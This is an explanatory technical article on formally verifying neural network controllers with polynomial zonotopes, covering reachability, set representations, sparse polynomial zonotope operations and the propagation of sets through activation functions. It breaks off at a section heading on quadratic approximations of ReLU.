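# Polynomial zonotopes for verifying neural network controllers

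## What has to be proved about a neural network controller, and why does the shape of the set matter?

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system, which engineers call the plant. Its input is the system's state, such as a drone's position, velocity and tilt, and its output is a command to the motors. Engineers train such controllers by reinforcement learning or by imitation of an existing controller, and neither method guarantees anything about starting states that did not occur in training. Closed-loop verification tries to provide that guarantee after training. A program takes the plant's differential equations, the trained network and a set of allowed starting states, and looks for a proof that the system stays safe, or reaches its goal, from every state in the set.

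Most programs of this kind use reachability analysis: they compute where a whole set of states can go instead of following one state at a time. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, represents these sets as polynomial zonotopes, whose points are the values of a polynomial in bounded variables. The kind of set matters because a badly chosen one can grow so fast during the computation that the program can't complete a proof, even for a controller that works.

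### The quadrotor benchmark

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which verification tools attempt a shared list of test problems. One problem involves a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Its state has twelve variables: three for position, three for velocity, and six for the body's angles and turning rates. At the start, each position and velocity coordinate may lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rates are zero. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updates three control inputs every 0.1 s. The drone must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s, during which the network runs 50 times.

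Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that no finite batch of simulations can establish that all trajectories meet a specification. Each simulated flight starts from a single point of a six-dimensional box. Flying from all 64 corners misses the interior, and a grid of ten values per coordinate takes a million flights and still leaves gaps.

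Simulation is much better at finding failures. In the same competition, a double pendulum may start with each of its four state variables between 1.0 and 1.3, and one of its two controllers breaks the specification when all four are at 1.3. Two tools found the failure by trying that corner, but other bad starting states may not be at corners. A simulator also solves the differential equations only approximately, so a run that seems to break the specification might not really do so. CORA therefore simulates random runs first and, if one seems to violate the specification, recomputes that run with reachability analysis before reporting a violation.

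### The loop, and why the network cannot be checked alone

The controller is a digital device, so it acts at fixed instants. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, give the standard formal description. Let τ be the length of a control cycle (0.1 s for the quadrotor), N the network and x the state of the plant. At time kτ the network computes

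uₖ = N(x(kτ)),

and until time (k+1)τ the plant moves according to

dx/dt = f(x, uₖ, w),

where w is a disturbance, such as a bounded error in the acceleration, and uₖ stays constant. The model treats the network's computation as instantaneous.

The proof must account for the input staying constant between evaluations of the network. On the competition's single pendulum, three tools prove that the controller meets its specification when the input is held for 0.05 s at a time. The fourth tool, immrax, uses the same network and pendulum but supports only continuous feedback, in which the network reacts at every instant. Sasaki and colleagues report that with continuous feedback, a run from one corner of the starting set misses the required region.

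Open-loop verification checks a network on its own, asking whether all outputs from a given set of inputs have some property. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses the term this way. The typical case, which CORA's website also uses, is an image classifier that should still give the right label when the image is noisy. The set passes through the network once. In the closed loop, it passes through again in every cycle, with the plant in between, and the property concerns the plant's state. There is usually no list of correct commands to check the network against.

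Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, came across a good illustration. They had trained a cruise controller on a linear model of two cars, and on that model it kept a safe distance to a braking car ahead, provided that car was not already slower than 27 m/s. Then they added a small friction term to the equations of motion and found violations at every speed range they tried. The network was unchanged. (The linear model also ran in discrete time and the other in continuous time, so friction may not be the whole explanation.)

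### Reachable sets and enclosures

The reachable set R(t) contains every state in which the loop can be at time t:

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀, and w(s) in W for all s up to t },

where X₀ is the set of allowed starting states and W the set of allowed disturbances. For a time interval, one takes the union over all its instants. The usual specifications then become statements about sets. A safety specification names a set of bad states, and R(t) must not touch it at any time up to the horizon. In the 2026 version of the cruise control problem, a state is bad if the gap to the car ahead is smaller than 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed, and the horizon is 5 s. A reach specification names a goal set. It is enough to find a time at which R(t) lies entirely inside the goal. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, since different trajectories might visit the goal at different times, but it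 is what tools can check. The quadrotor's specification is of this sort, with the extra demand that the drone remain at its altitude.

For nonlinear plants, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given state belongs to R(t). Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set that is guaranteed to contain R(t) and is usually larger. This guarantee holds at every cycle by induction. The first enclosure contains X₀, and each later one is computed to cover every state the system can reach from the previous enclosure during the next cycle. So if one enclosure contains all reachable states, the next one does too.

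If an enclosure stays clear of the bad states, so does the true reachable set, and the controller is safe. If it touches them, the result is inconclusive, because the overlapping points may be reachable or may be part of the excess. Xie and Alanwar label the two outcomes PROVEN and UNKNOWN, and stress that UNKNOWN carries no information. For example, JuliaReach cannot prove the quadrotor's specification from the full starting set, but the rival tool CORA can.

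Excess in the enclosure tends to compound, because the induction treats every point of the enclosure as a possible starting point for the next cycle, including points that the real system can never reach. The successors of those points enlarge the next enclosure. When this growth outpaces the controller's tendency to draw trajectories together, the enclosure becomes useless within a few cycles. This is called set explosion, and much of the work on set representations is meant to delay it until after the horizon.

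### What the network does to a set

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. With y₀ as the input, layer i computes

yᵢ = μ(Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ and the vector bᵢ come from training, and the activation function μ acts on each entry separately. Each entry is the output of one neuron. Three activation functions matter here:

- ReLU: μ(s) = max(0, s)
- sigmoid: μ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)
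- hyperbolic tangent, or tanh: μ(s) = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ) / (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)

ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves; sigmoid levels off at 0 and 1, and tanh at −1 and 1. The output layer often has no activation function.

For most kinds of set, a tool can carry out the matrix multiplication and the addition of bᵢ exactly. The difficulty comes from the activation functions. An exact result exists for ReLU networks, but Kochdumper and colleagues point out that it may consist of up to 2ᵛ convex pieces for v neurons. The cruise controller has 100 neurons, so the worst case is 2¹⁰⁰ pieces for a single cycle. In practice, tools mostly enclose the output as well.

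### Intervals, zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

Schilling and colleagues work through a small example in the plane that is useful for comparing the common kinds of set. Take all points with coordinates

x₁ = 1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a²
x₂ = 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b²

where a and b each range over [−1, 1]. The squares bend the set. Its area is at most 2.65.

This description is already a Taylor model with zero error. In general, a Taylor model is the set { p(a) + y : a in a box D, y in an interval I }, where p is a polynomial and I bounds the polynomial's approximation error. The CORA manual, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues (*Manual*), gives a one-dimensional example with an error term, in which cos(a) lies within 0.15 of 1 − 0.5a² for a between −1 and 1.

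In several dimensions, an interval is a box { x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i }. Interval arithmetic bounds each term of a formula separately and adds up the bounds. For the curved set, it yields [0.8, 3.2] × [0.1, 2.9], which has an area of 6.72. The tightest box has an area of 4.54, but finding it requires minimising and maximising the polynomials, which is easy here but takes a lot of computation in general.

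A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each with its own factor:

{ c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ : every ζⱼ between −1 and 1 }.

A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre c. Schilling and colleagues enclose the curved set in the zonotope with centre (2, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). The first two generators reproduce the linear terms in a and b. The other two cover the squared terms, since 0.6a² and 0.6b² always lie between 0 and 0.6. The zonotope's area is 4.84, which is smaller than that of the box from interval arithmetic but still far above the curved set's area of 2.65.

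A star set has the same form as a zonotope, except that the factors must satisfy a condition P instead of each ranging freely over [−1, 1]:

{ c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₘgₘ : (ζ₁, …, ζₘ) in P }.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) states the general definition, in which P can be any set. The tools for neural networks define P by linear inequalities, which makes the star set a convex polytope. In the example, ζ₁ stands for a, and ζ₃, the factor of (0.3, 0), stands for 2a² − 1. The zonotope lets the two vary independently. But 2a² − 1 is never smaller than 2a − 1.5, so adding the inequality ζ₃ ≥ 2ζ₁ − 1.5 keeps every point of the curved set. This inequality raises the lower bound on x₁ from 0.8 to 1.175, close to the true minimum of about 1.196. Finding such bounds now requires solving small optimisation problems, whereas for a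 zonotope one only adds up absolute values.

### Where the excess comes from

More inequalities would tighten the star set further, up to a limit. The curved set contains the points (3.2, 2.3), where a = −1 and b = 1, and (2.2, 2.9), where a = 1 and b = 1. It does not contain their midpoint, (2.7, 2.6), because x₂ can reach 2.6 only if a is at least 0, and x₁ then cannot exceed 2.2. A convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so every box, zonotope or convex star set that encloses the curved set must include (2.7, 2.6). If that point is a bad state, no convex enclosure of the whole set can prove safety.

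The reachable sets of nonlinear systems are in general non-convex, so a tight enclosure needs either a non-convex set representation or splitting, which means cutting the set into smaller pieces and analysing each separately (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019, *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*). Splitting quickly increases the computation, since halving each of the quadrotor's six uncertain coordinates once turns one problem into 64. Like the plant, the network can turn a convex set into a non-convex one. When Kochdumper and colleagues passed a square through randomly generated networks with only 50 hidden neurons, the exact output set was non-convex.

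Excess also arises when a computation treats quantities that depend on each other as independent. The CORA manual bounds sin(x₁)·x₂ + x₁² for x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.84, which would require x₁ to be −1 in the sine and 0 in the square. A Taylor model, which keeps x₁ as one variable throughout, gives −0.23.

In a control loop, the link that matters most is the one between the state and the control input. Suppose, as a toy case, that the plant is dx/dt = u, the controller is u = −x, and each cycle lasts 0.5 s. After one cycle the state is x + 0.5u = 0.5x, so a starting interval of [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. If a tool instead passes the possible states, [−1, 1], and the possible inputs, also [−1, 1], to the plant analysis as two unrelated sets, the analysis must allow for pairs that this controller never produces, such as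 a state of 1 with an input of 1. The result is then [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten cycles the true interval has a half-width of 0.001 and the computed one a half-width of 58. After 50 cycles, the length of the quadrotor's flight, the computed half-width is above 600 million.

Real tools seldom lose the link between state and input as completely as this, but Schilling and colleagues describe the same mechanism in tools that combine one program for the network with another for the plant. The two programs use different kinds of set, and each conversion between them discards some of the dependencies, in every cycle. The toy case lost the link even though both intervals were exact, so a tighter enclosure of the network's output does not fix the problem. The state and the input have to share variables, which polynomial zonotopes allow, and polynomial zonotopes can also represent curved sets.

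## What is a sparse polynomial zonotope, and how does one compute with it?

In an ordinary zonotope, each generator has its own factor, so the generators vary independently and the set cannot curve. In a polynomial zonotope, each generator is multiplied by a product of powers of factors, such as a₁³a₂, and the same factor can occur in several products. The powers let the set curve, and the repeated factors make its coordinates depend on one another. The curved set from the previous section, with terms in a, b, a² and b², is a polynomial zonotope with generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), so it needs no enclosure.

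### The definition

In the notation of Kochdumper (2022), in *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, his doctoral thesis, a sparse polynomial zonotope is the set

{ c + m₁g₁ + … + mₕgₕ + b₁k₁ + … + b_q k_q : every aₖ and every bⱼ between −1 and 1 },

where each mᵢ is a monomial, that is, a product of powers of the factors a₁ to aₚ:

mᵢ = a₁^E(1,i) · a₂^E(2,i) · … · aₚ^E(p,i).

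A tool stores five things:

- the centre c, which is usually not a centre of symmetry;
- the dependent generators g₁ to gₕ, as the columns of a matrix G;
- the independent generators k₁ to k_q, as the columns of a matrix GI;
- the exponent matrix E, with a row for each dependent factor and a column for each dependent generator;
- the identifiers, one whole number for each dependent factor.

The dependent factors are the a's. They may occur in several monomials. Each independent factor bⱼ multiplies a single generator and occurs nowhere else.

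The independent part isn't needed to describe the shape, since renaming b₁ as another dependent factor leaves the set unchanged. The distinction is there to save computing time. Operations on dependent generators are exact but slow, while operations on independent generators are fast but often give only an enclosure. Kochdumper therefore recommends making the large generators dependent and the small ones independent.

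### An example in the plane

Kochdumper and Althoff introduce the definition with the set

x₁ = 4 + 2a₁ + a₂ + 2a₁³a₂ + b₁
x₂ = 4 + 2a₂ + 2a₁³a₂.

Its centre is (4, 4), and its only independent generator is (1, 0). The dependent generators and their exponents are:

| Generator | Exponent of a₁ | Exponent of a₂ | Monomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | a₁ |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | a₂ |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 1 | a₁³a₂ |

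One can build the set by adding one term at a time. The centre is a point. The term (2, 0)a₁ stretches it into a horizontal segment from (2, 4) to (6, 4), and (1, 2)a₂ sweeps that segment into a parallelogram with corners (1, 2), (5, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 6). So far, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

The mixed term (2, 2)a₁³a₂ moves each point of the parallelogram by an amount that depends on the point's position. On the right edge, where a₁ = 1, the term adds to the effect of a₂, and the edge lengthens into a segment from (3, 0) to (9, 8). On the left edge, where a₁ = −1, it cancels the vertical effect of a₂, and the edge becomes a horizontal segment at height 4. The bottom edge becomes an S-shaped curve from (3, 4) to (3, 0). Finally, (1, 0)b₁ lets each point shift sideways by up to 1 in either direction. This range is the same for every point because b₁ occurs in no other term.

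The finished set contains (0, 4) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint (1, 2), because the smallest possible x₁ is 2 when x₂ = 2. The set has four generators in two dimensions, so its order is 2.

CORA's *Polynomial Zonotope* page shows how to build this set by passing c, G, GI and E to one command. ROAHM Lab, a robotics group at the University of Michigan, uses the same components in a PyTorch library.

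### The dense form of 2013

Althoff (2013) introduced polynomial zonotopes, which predate their sparse form, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* to avoid splitting sets. Most reachability programs of the time replaced the plant's differential equations with linear ones over each short time step and added a bound on the error. For large sets that error became too big, and the program had to split the set into pieces. Althoff used a quadratic approximation instead. A quadratic map can turn a convex set into a non-convex one, and enclosing the result in a convex set would have lost the accuracy gained, so Althoff needed a way to represent non-convex sets.

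The first of his three test cases was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables whose trajectories settle into a repeating cycle. Using polynomial zonotopes, the program followed the set around a complete cycle without splitting it. When the program used ordinary zonotopes with the same number of generators, the enclosure grew without bound unless it was split.

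The 2013 form has a slot for every possible monomial up to a fixed total degree, whether or not the monomial occurs. For p factors and total degree μ, the number of generators, counting the centre, is the binomial coefficient

(μ + p)! / (μ! · p!).

The example above has two factors and a total degree of 4, because the exponents in a₁³a₂ add up to 4. The formula gives 15, so the dense form would store the centre and 14 generators, 11 of which would be zero. For the oscillator, Althoff used 20 dependent factors, which required 230 dependent generators even at a total degree of 2.

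Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the problem with the one-term set a₁·a₂·…·a₁₉·a₂₀¹⁰. They say the sparse form needs one generator for it and the dense form needs 30,045,015. That second figure is correct for 20 factors and a total degree of 10, but the product has a total degree of 29, for which the formula gives about 28 trillion. In his thesis, Kochdumper replaces the product with the sum a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₉ + a₂₀¹⁰, which does have a total degree of 10. The sparse form needs 20 generators for this sum, compared with 30,045,015 for the dense form.

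The sparse form also removes the need to choose a maximum degree in advance. When a higher power arises, a program can add a column to the exponent matrix and decide later which terms to keep. With a fixed maximum, it would have to enclose every power above that maximum immediately.

### Affine maps, identifiers and two ways to add

An affine map multiplies every point by a matrix M and adds a vector v, as a layer of a network does before its activation functions. For a polynomial zonotope, the new centre is Mc + v and the new generators are the columns of MG and M·GI, while the exponents and identifiers do not change. The result is exact, including the independent part.

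Addition takes more care, because the result depends on whether the two sets share factors. In the toy loop of the previous section, the next state was x + 0.5u, with u = −x. If the state is a₁ and the input is written with the same factor, as −a₁, the sum is a₁ − 0.5a₁ = 0.5a₁, which is correct. If the program instead gives the input its own factor, a₂, the sum is a₁ − 0.5a₂, and its range is three times as wide.

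The identifiers distinguish these cases. Two factors with the same identifier are the same variable, even in different sets. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses the same device in a related representation and illustrates it by subtracting a factor with range [−1, 1] from itself. The result is 0 if the program tracks identifiers, but [−2, 2] if it uses only the two intervals.

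Two sets can therefore be added in two ways. The Minkowski sum consists of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. To compute it, the program adds the centres, puts the generators side by side and issues new identifiers, so that the sets share no factors. This is the right operation for unrelated sets, such as a state and a new disturbance. Exact addition preserves the factors that the sets share. The program first gives both sets the same list of identifiers, adding a row of zeros to a set's E for each factor it lacks, and then adds the centres and puts the generators side by side as before.

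An example from Kochdumper's thesis shows how much the Minkowski sum can overestimate a curved set. Let s range over the set (2, 1)a₁ + (0, 2)a₂ + (1, 1)a₁a₂³, and let M be the matrix with rows (−0.5, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.6). The first coordinate of the points s + Ms ranges from −1.5 to 2.3, but the Minkowski sum gives a range of about −3.98 to 4.5, more than twice as wide. In this case one could avoid the overestimate by adding the identity matrix to M and applying the result to the set, but that isn't possible in general. Althoff's reachability algorithm, for instance, has to add the effects of the plant's linear and quadratic terms at every time step, and it computes both from the same starting set.

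The "exact" operation preserves only the links between the two sets that are expressed through dependent factors. It treats their independent generators as unrelated, even if both sets were computed from the same earlier set.

A wrong identifier is also more dangerous than a missing one. Losing a link only enlarges the enclosure, so the worst outcome is an inconclusive result. If two unrelated factors share an identifier, however, exact addition can produce a set that is too small, and a proof based on it would be invalid. CORA's algorithms therefore generate new unique identifiers for every new source of uncertainty. The rival tool JuliaReach has a function for this purpose, but according to its documentation it returns the integers from 1 to n, so two separate calls return the same numbers. Users adding two unrelated sets in JuliaReach should therefore use the Minkowski sum or renumber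 the factors.

Identifiers also let a variable keep its meaning through the whole computation. For example, a₁ can stand for a drone's starting altitude throughout. To find where the drone can get from the upper half of its starting range, one substitutes 0.5 + 0.5a₁′ for a₁ in the final set, with a₁′ again between −1 and 1. In *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019) used this method to enclose such subsets almost instantly, instead of repeating the entire reachability analysis as was previously necessary.

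### Merging equal monomials

After an exact addition, the same monomial may occur more than once. The operation "compact" finds identical columns in the exponent matrix and adds up their generators. It also moves any generator whose exponents are all zero into the centre, since such a term is a constant. Kochdumper's example is

(−1, 2) + (1, 0)a₁ + (2, 1) + (0, 2)a₁ + (2, −1)a₁²a₂,

which becomes

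(1, 3) + (1, 2)a₁ + (2, −1)a₁²a₂.

The set is the same but now has two generators instead of four. The order of operations can matter. If a program enclosed this set in a zonotope without merging first, it would give the two terms in a₁ separate factors and turn one segment into a parallelogram.

The slowest step is finding the equal columns, which a program does by sorting them. JuliaReach applies the same two rules and also combines independent generators that point in the same or the opposite direction. This is also exact. For example, b₁k + 2b₂k covers the same points as 3b₁k.

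### Products, and why independent factors do not survive them

Curving a flat set requires products of coordinates, because sums and affine maps keep it flat. These products arise wherever a polynomial replaces an activation function or the plant's equations. The basic operation for computing them is the quadratic map. Given matrices Q₁ to Qₘ, it sends each point s to a point whose i-th coordinate is sᵀQᵢs. With suitable matrices, these coordinates can be any linear combinations of squares and pairwise products of the coordinates of s, and repeating the map can build higher powers.

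When a set has no independent generators, the program multiplies the polynomial out. It pairs each term with each term, adds their exponents, and computes the i-th entry of the new generator as gⱼᵀQᵢgₗ. Squaring the second coordinate of the example above gives

(4 + 2a₂ + 2a₁³a₂)² = 16 + 16a₂ + 16a₁³a₂ + 4a₂² + 8a₁³a₂² + 4a₁⁶a₂².

This is again a polynomial zonotope, and it is exact, but it has five generators instead of two. In general, pairing the terms turns h dependent generators into h² + 2h, and merging equal monomials leaves at most h(h + 3)/2.

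Now take a set with an independent factor, s = 1 + a₁ + 0.1b₁. Its square is

1 + 2a₁ + a₁² + 0.2b₁ + 0.2a₁b₁ + 0.01b₁².

The terms in a₁ and a₁² are no problem. But b₁ now occurs in three places, and by definition an independent factor may occur in only one. A program has two ways out. It can promote b₁ to a dependent factor and keep everything, which would be exact. Or it can enclose the offending products, which is what CORA does. The product a₁b₁ always lies between −1 and 1, so a new independent factor b₂ can take its place. The square b₁² lies between 0 and 1, so 0.5 + 0.5b₃ covers it. The result is

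1.005 + 2a₁ + a₁² + 0.2b₁ + 0.2b₂ + 0.005b₃.

Its range is [−0.4, 4.41]. The true range of the square is [0, 4.41], so the upper end is exact but the lower end is 0.4 too low. The error arises at a₁ = −1, where 0.2b₁ and 0.2a₁b₁ cancel in the true square, but the new factors b₁ and b₂ can both be −1. If the independent generator were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the lower end would be −0.04. Losing the dependence between small generators adds little error at first, which is why only small generators are kept independent.

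Kochdumper and colleagues say that they could obtain the exact result by introducing new dependent factors, but that they enclose it for computational reasons. Suppose a set has 10 dependent and 10 independent factors, and a program applies three quadratic maps in a row, which raises the total degree to 8. A full polynomial of that degree has 43,757 nonconstant terms in the 10 dependent factors, and 3,108,104 if the 10 independent factors are made dependent too. The enclosure also creates many independent generators, but these have no exponents to track, and a program can reduce their number with the fast methods that exist for ordinary zonotopes. Even 43,757 terms would be far too many, so in practice a tool reduces the order between steps.

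### Enclosing the set in a zonotope or an interval

Finding the largest value of a coordinate over a polynomial zonotope requires maximising a polynomial, which Kochdumper and colleagues consider infeasible to do for every neuron of a network. Programs therefore often use a zonotope that encloses the set instead.

The recipe replaces each monomial with a new independent factor. Most monomials can take any value between −1 and 1, so their generators stay the same. A monomial whose exponents are all even, such as a₁² or a₁²a₂⁴, cannot be negative, so its range is [0, 1]. One can write this range as 0.5 + 0.5b with b between −1 and 1. For these monomials, the program adds half of the generator to the centre and keeps the other half as a generator. For the curved set of the previous section, this moves the centre from (1.7, 1.2) to (2, 1.5) and halves the generators (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6). The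 result is the same zonotope that Schilling and colleagues used there.

An interval enclosure then only requires adding absolute values. For the example with centre (4, 4), it gives [−2, 10] for x₁ and [0, 8] for x₂. The interval for x₂ is exact, but the true range of x₁ is [0, 10].

The recipe discards the link between monomials. For example, the one-dimensional set a₁ − a₁a₂² equals a₁(1 − a₂²), and since the bracket lies between 0 and 1, the set's range is [−1, 1]. The zonotope treats a₁ and a₁a₂² as independent and gives [−2, 2], which is twice as wide. The halving rule does not apply here because a₁ has an odd exponent in both terms. When the rule does apply, it tightens the enclosure but does not restore the link. For a₁² − a₁²a₂², whose true range is [0, 1], it gives [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2].

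Tighter bounds are possible but take longer to compute. To bound the set in one direction, a program can project it onto that direction and bound the resulting polynomial by a better method than adding absolute values, such as Bernstein polynomials. The contribution of the independent generators is exact either way. A program can also split the range of a factor first. For a₁ − a₁a₂², cutting the range of a₂ at zero and multiplying out again gives each half a zonotope range of [−1.5, 1.5]. This removes half of the excess, but everything must be computed twice.

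The table lists the computational complexities that Kochdumper derives, assuming that the numbers of factors and generators grow in proportion to the dimension n. This assumption holds as long as the program keeps the order below a fixed limit.

| Operation | Exact? | Growth of cost with n |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map with a square matrix | Yes | n³ |
| Minkowski sum | Yes, if the sets are unrelated | n |
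| Exact addition | Yes, for links through dependent factors | n² log n |
| Compact | Yes | n² log n |
| Quadratic map to n coordinates | Only without independent generators | n⁴ |
| Enclosure in a zonotope | No | n² |

In the dense form of 2013, the quadratic map took O(n⁵) operations. None of the complexities in the table is exponential, but they omit constant factors that depend on the order. At a high order, processing the many pairs of generators in the quadratic map dominates the running time.

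### Turning other sets into polynomial zonotopes

The starting states in a verification problem usually form a box, which is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. To convert a zonotope to a sparse polynomial zonotope, a program gives each generator its own dependent factor with exponent 1, so the exponent matrix is the identity matrix. The quadrotor of the previous section has six uncertain coordinates, so the computation begins with six factors, one for each coordinate.

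Bounded polytopes are a less obvious case, because many of them are not symmetric. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes*, proved that every bounded polytope has an exact representation in which all exponents are 0 or 1. The proof builds the polytope up from its corners. Two points p and q span the segment 0.5(p + q) + 0.5(p − q)a₁. To connect that segment with a third point r, one takes

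0.5(1 + a₂) · (point of the segment) + 0.5(1 − a₂) · r.

At a₂ = 1 this gives the segment, at a₂ = −1 the point r, and in between it fills the triangle. For the corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the result is

(0.5, 1) + (0.5, 0)a₁ + (0.5, −1)a₂ + (0.5, 0)a₁a₂.

No ordinary zonotope can equal a triangle, since a triangle has no centre of symmetry. The mixed term a₁a₂ lets a polynomial zonotope form one by narrowing the figure as a₂ falls.

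The converse of the theorem is false. The same paper gives a polytope represented with exponents 0 and 1, and shows that swapping two of its generators produces a set that is not a polytope. The conversion starts from the polytope's corners, which can be numerous. A 20-dimensional box has more than a million corners, but as a zonotope it needs only 20 generators. A star set is given as a list of inequalities, so a program would have to compute its corners first.

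Sparse polynomial zonotopes handle intersection poorly. A point lies in two of them when their polynomials both equal it, which requires an equation between their factors, and the definition doesn't allow such equations. CORA's *Constrained Polynomial Zonotope* (2023) page defines an extension in which the dependent factors must also satisfy polynomial equations, and Kochdumper's thesis shows that intersections and unions of constrained polynomial zonotopes are also constrained polynomial zonotopes.

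### Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Converting a Taylor model to a polynomial zonotope is straightforward. The polynomial's coefficients become dependent generators, and the error interval becomes one independent generator along each axis. For example, the CORA manual's Taylor model for cos(a), which is 1 − 0.5a² with an error of at most 0.15, becomes a polynomial zonotope with centre 1, dependent generator −0.5 for a₁², and independent generator 0.15.

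If the polynomial's variables do not all range over [−1, 1], the program has to rescale them and expand the polynomial. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, substituting x = 0.5 + 0.5a₁ turns x² into 0.25 + 0.5a₁ + 0.25a₁². For polynomials of high degree in many variables, the number of terms can grow exponentially with the dimension, so this conversion can take a lot of computation.

The other direction works too. One treats the independent factors as additional variables of the polynomial and sets the error interval to zero. Althoff had already remarked in 2013 that the two representations describe the same sets, and Kochdumper's thesis gives the conversion both ways. (The paper on polytopes had still stated that Taylor models cannot represent arbitrary polytopes. The triangle above, read as a Taylor model without an error term, is a counterexample.)

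In computation, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models differ mainly in what happens to their error terms. Suppose the error is a square with half-width 1 and the plant rotates its state by 45 degrees in each step. For a polynomial zonotope, the program rotates the independent generators, which still represent the tilted square exactly. A Taylor model allows only an upright box as its error term, so the program has to enclose the tilted square in a bigger box, with half-width √2. After eight steps, the rotations have completed a full turn and the generators are back where they started, but the box's half-width has grown to (√2)⁸ = 16. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. With a zonotope remainder, linear maps cause no wrapping, but order reduction and nonlinear terms still cause some.

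How much this matters in practice depends on the problem. In the experiment with random networks mentioned in the previous section, Kochdumper and colleagues found that Taylor models followed some of the curvature of the output set but enclosed it less tightly than polynomial zonotopes. They attribute this to the zonotope remainder and a better choice of polynomial for the activation functions, but their comparison does not separate the two effects. On the Van der Pol oscillator, which involves no neural network, Althoff found that his method and Flow*, a tool based on Taylor models, gave similarly accurate enclosures. His method, which uses polynomial zonotopes, took 23.2 s, and Flow* took 46.1 s.

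## How does a polynomial zonotope pass through ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons?

A polynomial zonotope can be mapped exactly through any polynomial, including the linear step that applies a layer's weights and biases. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are not polynomials, so accuracy is lost at the activation functions. Kochdumper and colleagues replace each activation function with a polynomial that stays close to it and add a bound on the difference.

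### The layer algorithm

The program works through the network layer by layer and, within a layer, neuron by neuron. For a neuron with activation function μ, it takes five steps:

1. It applies the neuron's weights and bias to the current set. The result is a one-dimensional polynomial zonotope containing every possible input x of the neuron.
2. It computes bounds l and u such that l ≤ x ≤ u.
3. It chooses a polynomial g that is close to μ on [l, u]. Kochdumper and colleagues mostly use quadratic ones.
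4. It evaluates g on the one-dimensional set from step 1.
5. It finds two numbers between which μ(x) − g(x) lies for every x in [l, u], and adds the interval between them to the result.

The outputs of all the neurons then become the coordinates of a new polynomial zonotope, which is the input to the next layer. Since all neurons in a layer take the same set as input, their outputs share the same dependent factors and remain dependent on one another.

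The result is an enclosure because μ(x) equals g(x) plus the difference μ(x) − g(x). Step 4 covers the first term and step 5 the second. If a layer's input set contains all true inputs, its output set therefore contains all true outputs.

A small network illustrates the steps. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, which receive x and x + 2. The output y is the first neuron's output minus the second's, plus 2. This simplifies to y = max(0, x) − x, so the true range of y is [0, 1].

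The program writes x as a dependent factor a. The second neuron's input lies between 1 and 3, where ReLU changes nothing, so its output is exactly 2 + a. For the first neuron the program can use g(x) = 0.25(x + 1)², which on [−1, 1] is never below ReLU and at most 0.25 above it. The difference μ(x) − g(x) therefore lies in [−0.25, 0], which one can write as −0.125 + 0.125b with a new factor b. The first neuron's output is then 0.125 + 0.5a + 0.25a² + 0.125b, and

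y = 0.125 − 0.5a + 0.25a² + 0.125b.

This set has the range [−0.25, 1]. Keeping only an interval for each neuron, [0, 1] and [1, 3], would give [−1, 2]. An ordinary zonotope, with the linear approximation described below, gives [−0.5, 1].

However, the tighter set does not automatically give the program tighter bounds. The quick bounding method from the previous section, which adds up absolute values, also returns [−0.5, 1] for this set. Cutting the range of a at zero before bounding raises the lower end to about −0.31. Step 2 uses the quick method to compute l and u, so some of the precision a curved set gains in one layer can be lost in the next.

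If the bounds l and u on a neuron's input are loose, the polynomial has to fit the activation function over a range that the input never reaches, which makes the error larger. Loose bounds can also introduce error where there would otherwise be none. A ReLU neuron needs no approximation if l ≥ 0, where g(x) = x is exact, or if u ≤ 0, where g(x) = 0 is exact, but a slightly loose bound can push the interval across zero, so that the neuron has to be approximated. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) analyses the same network several times with polynomials of increasing degree and keeps the tightest l and u found so far.

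Step 4 multiplies out the terms and merges equal monomials. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, applying the polynomial x + x² to the set 1 + a + 2a² and multiplying out term by term produces ten generators with only four different monomials. To merge them faster, they sort the exponents once at the start and keep them sorted through all the multiplications, so the program never has to sort the long final list from scratch.

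### Quadratic approximations of ReLU

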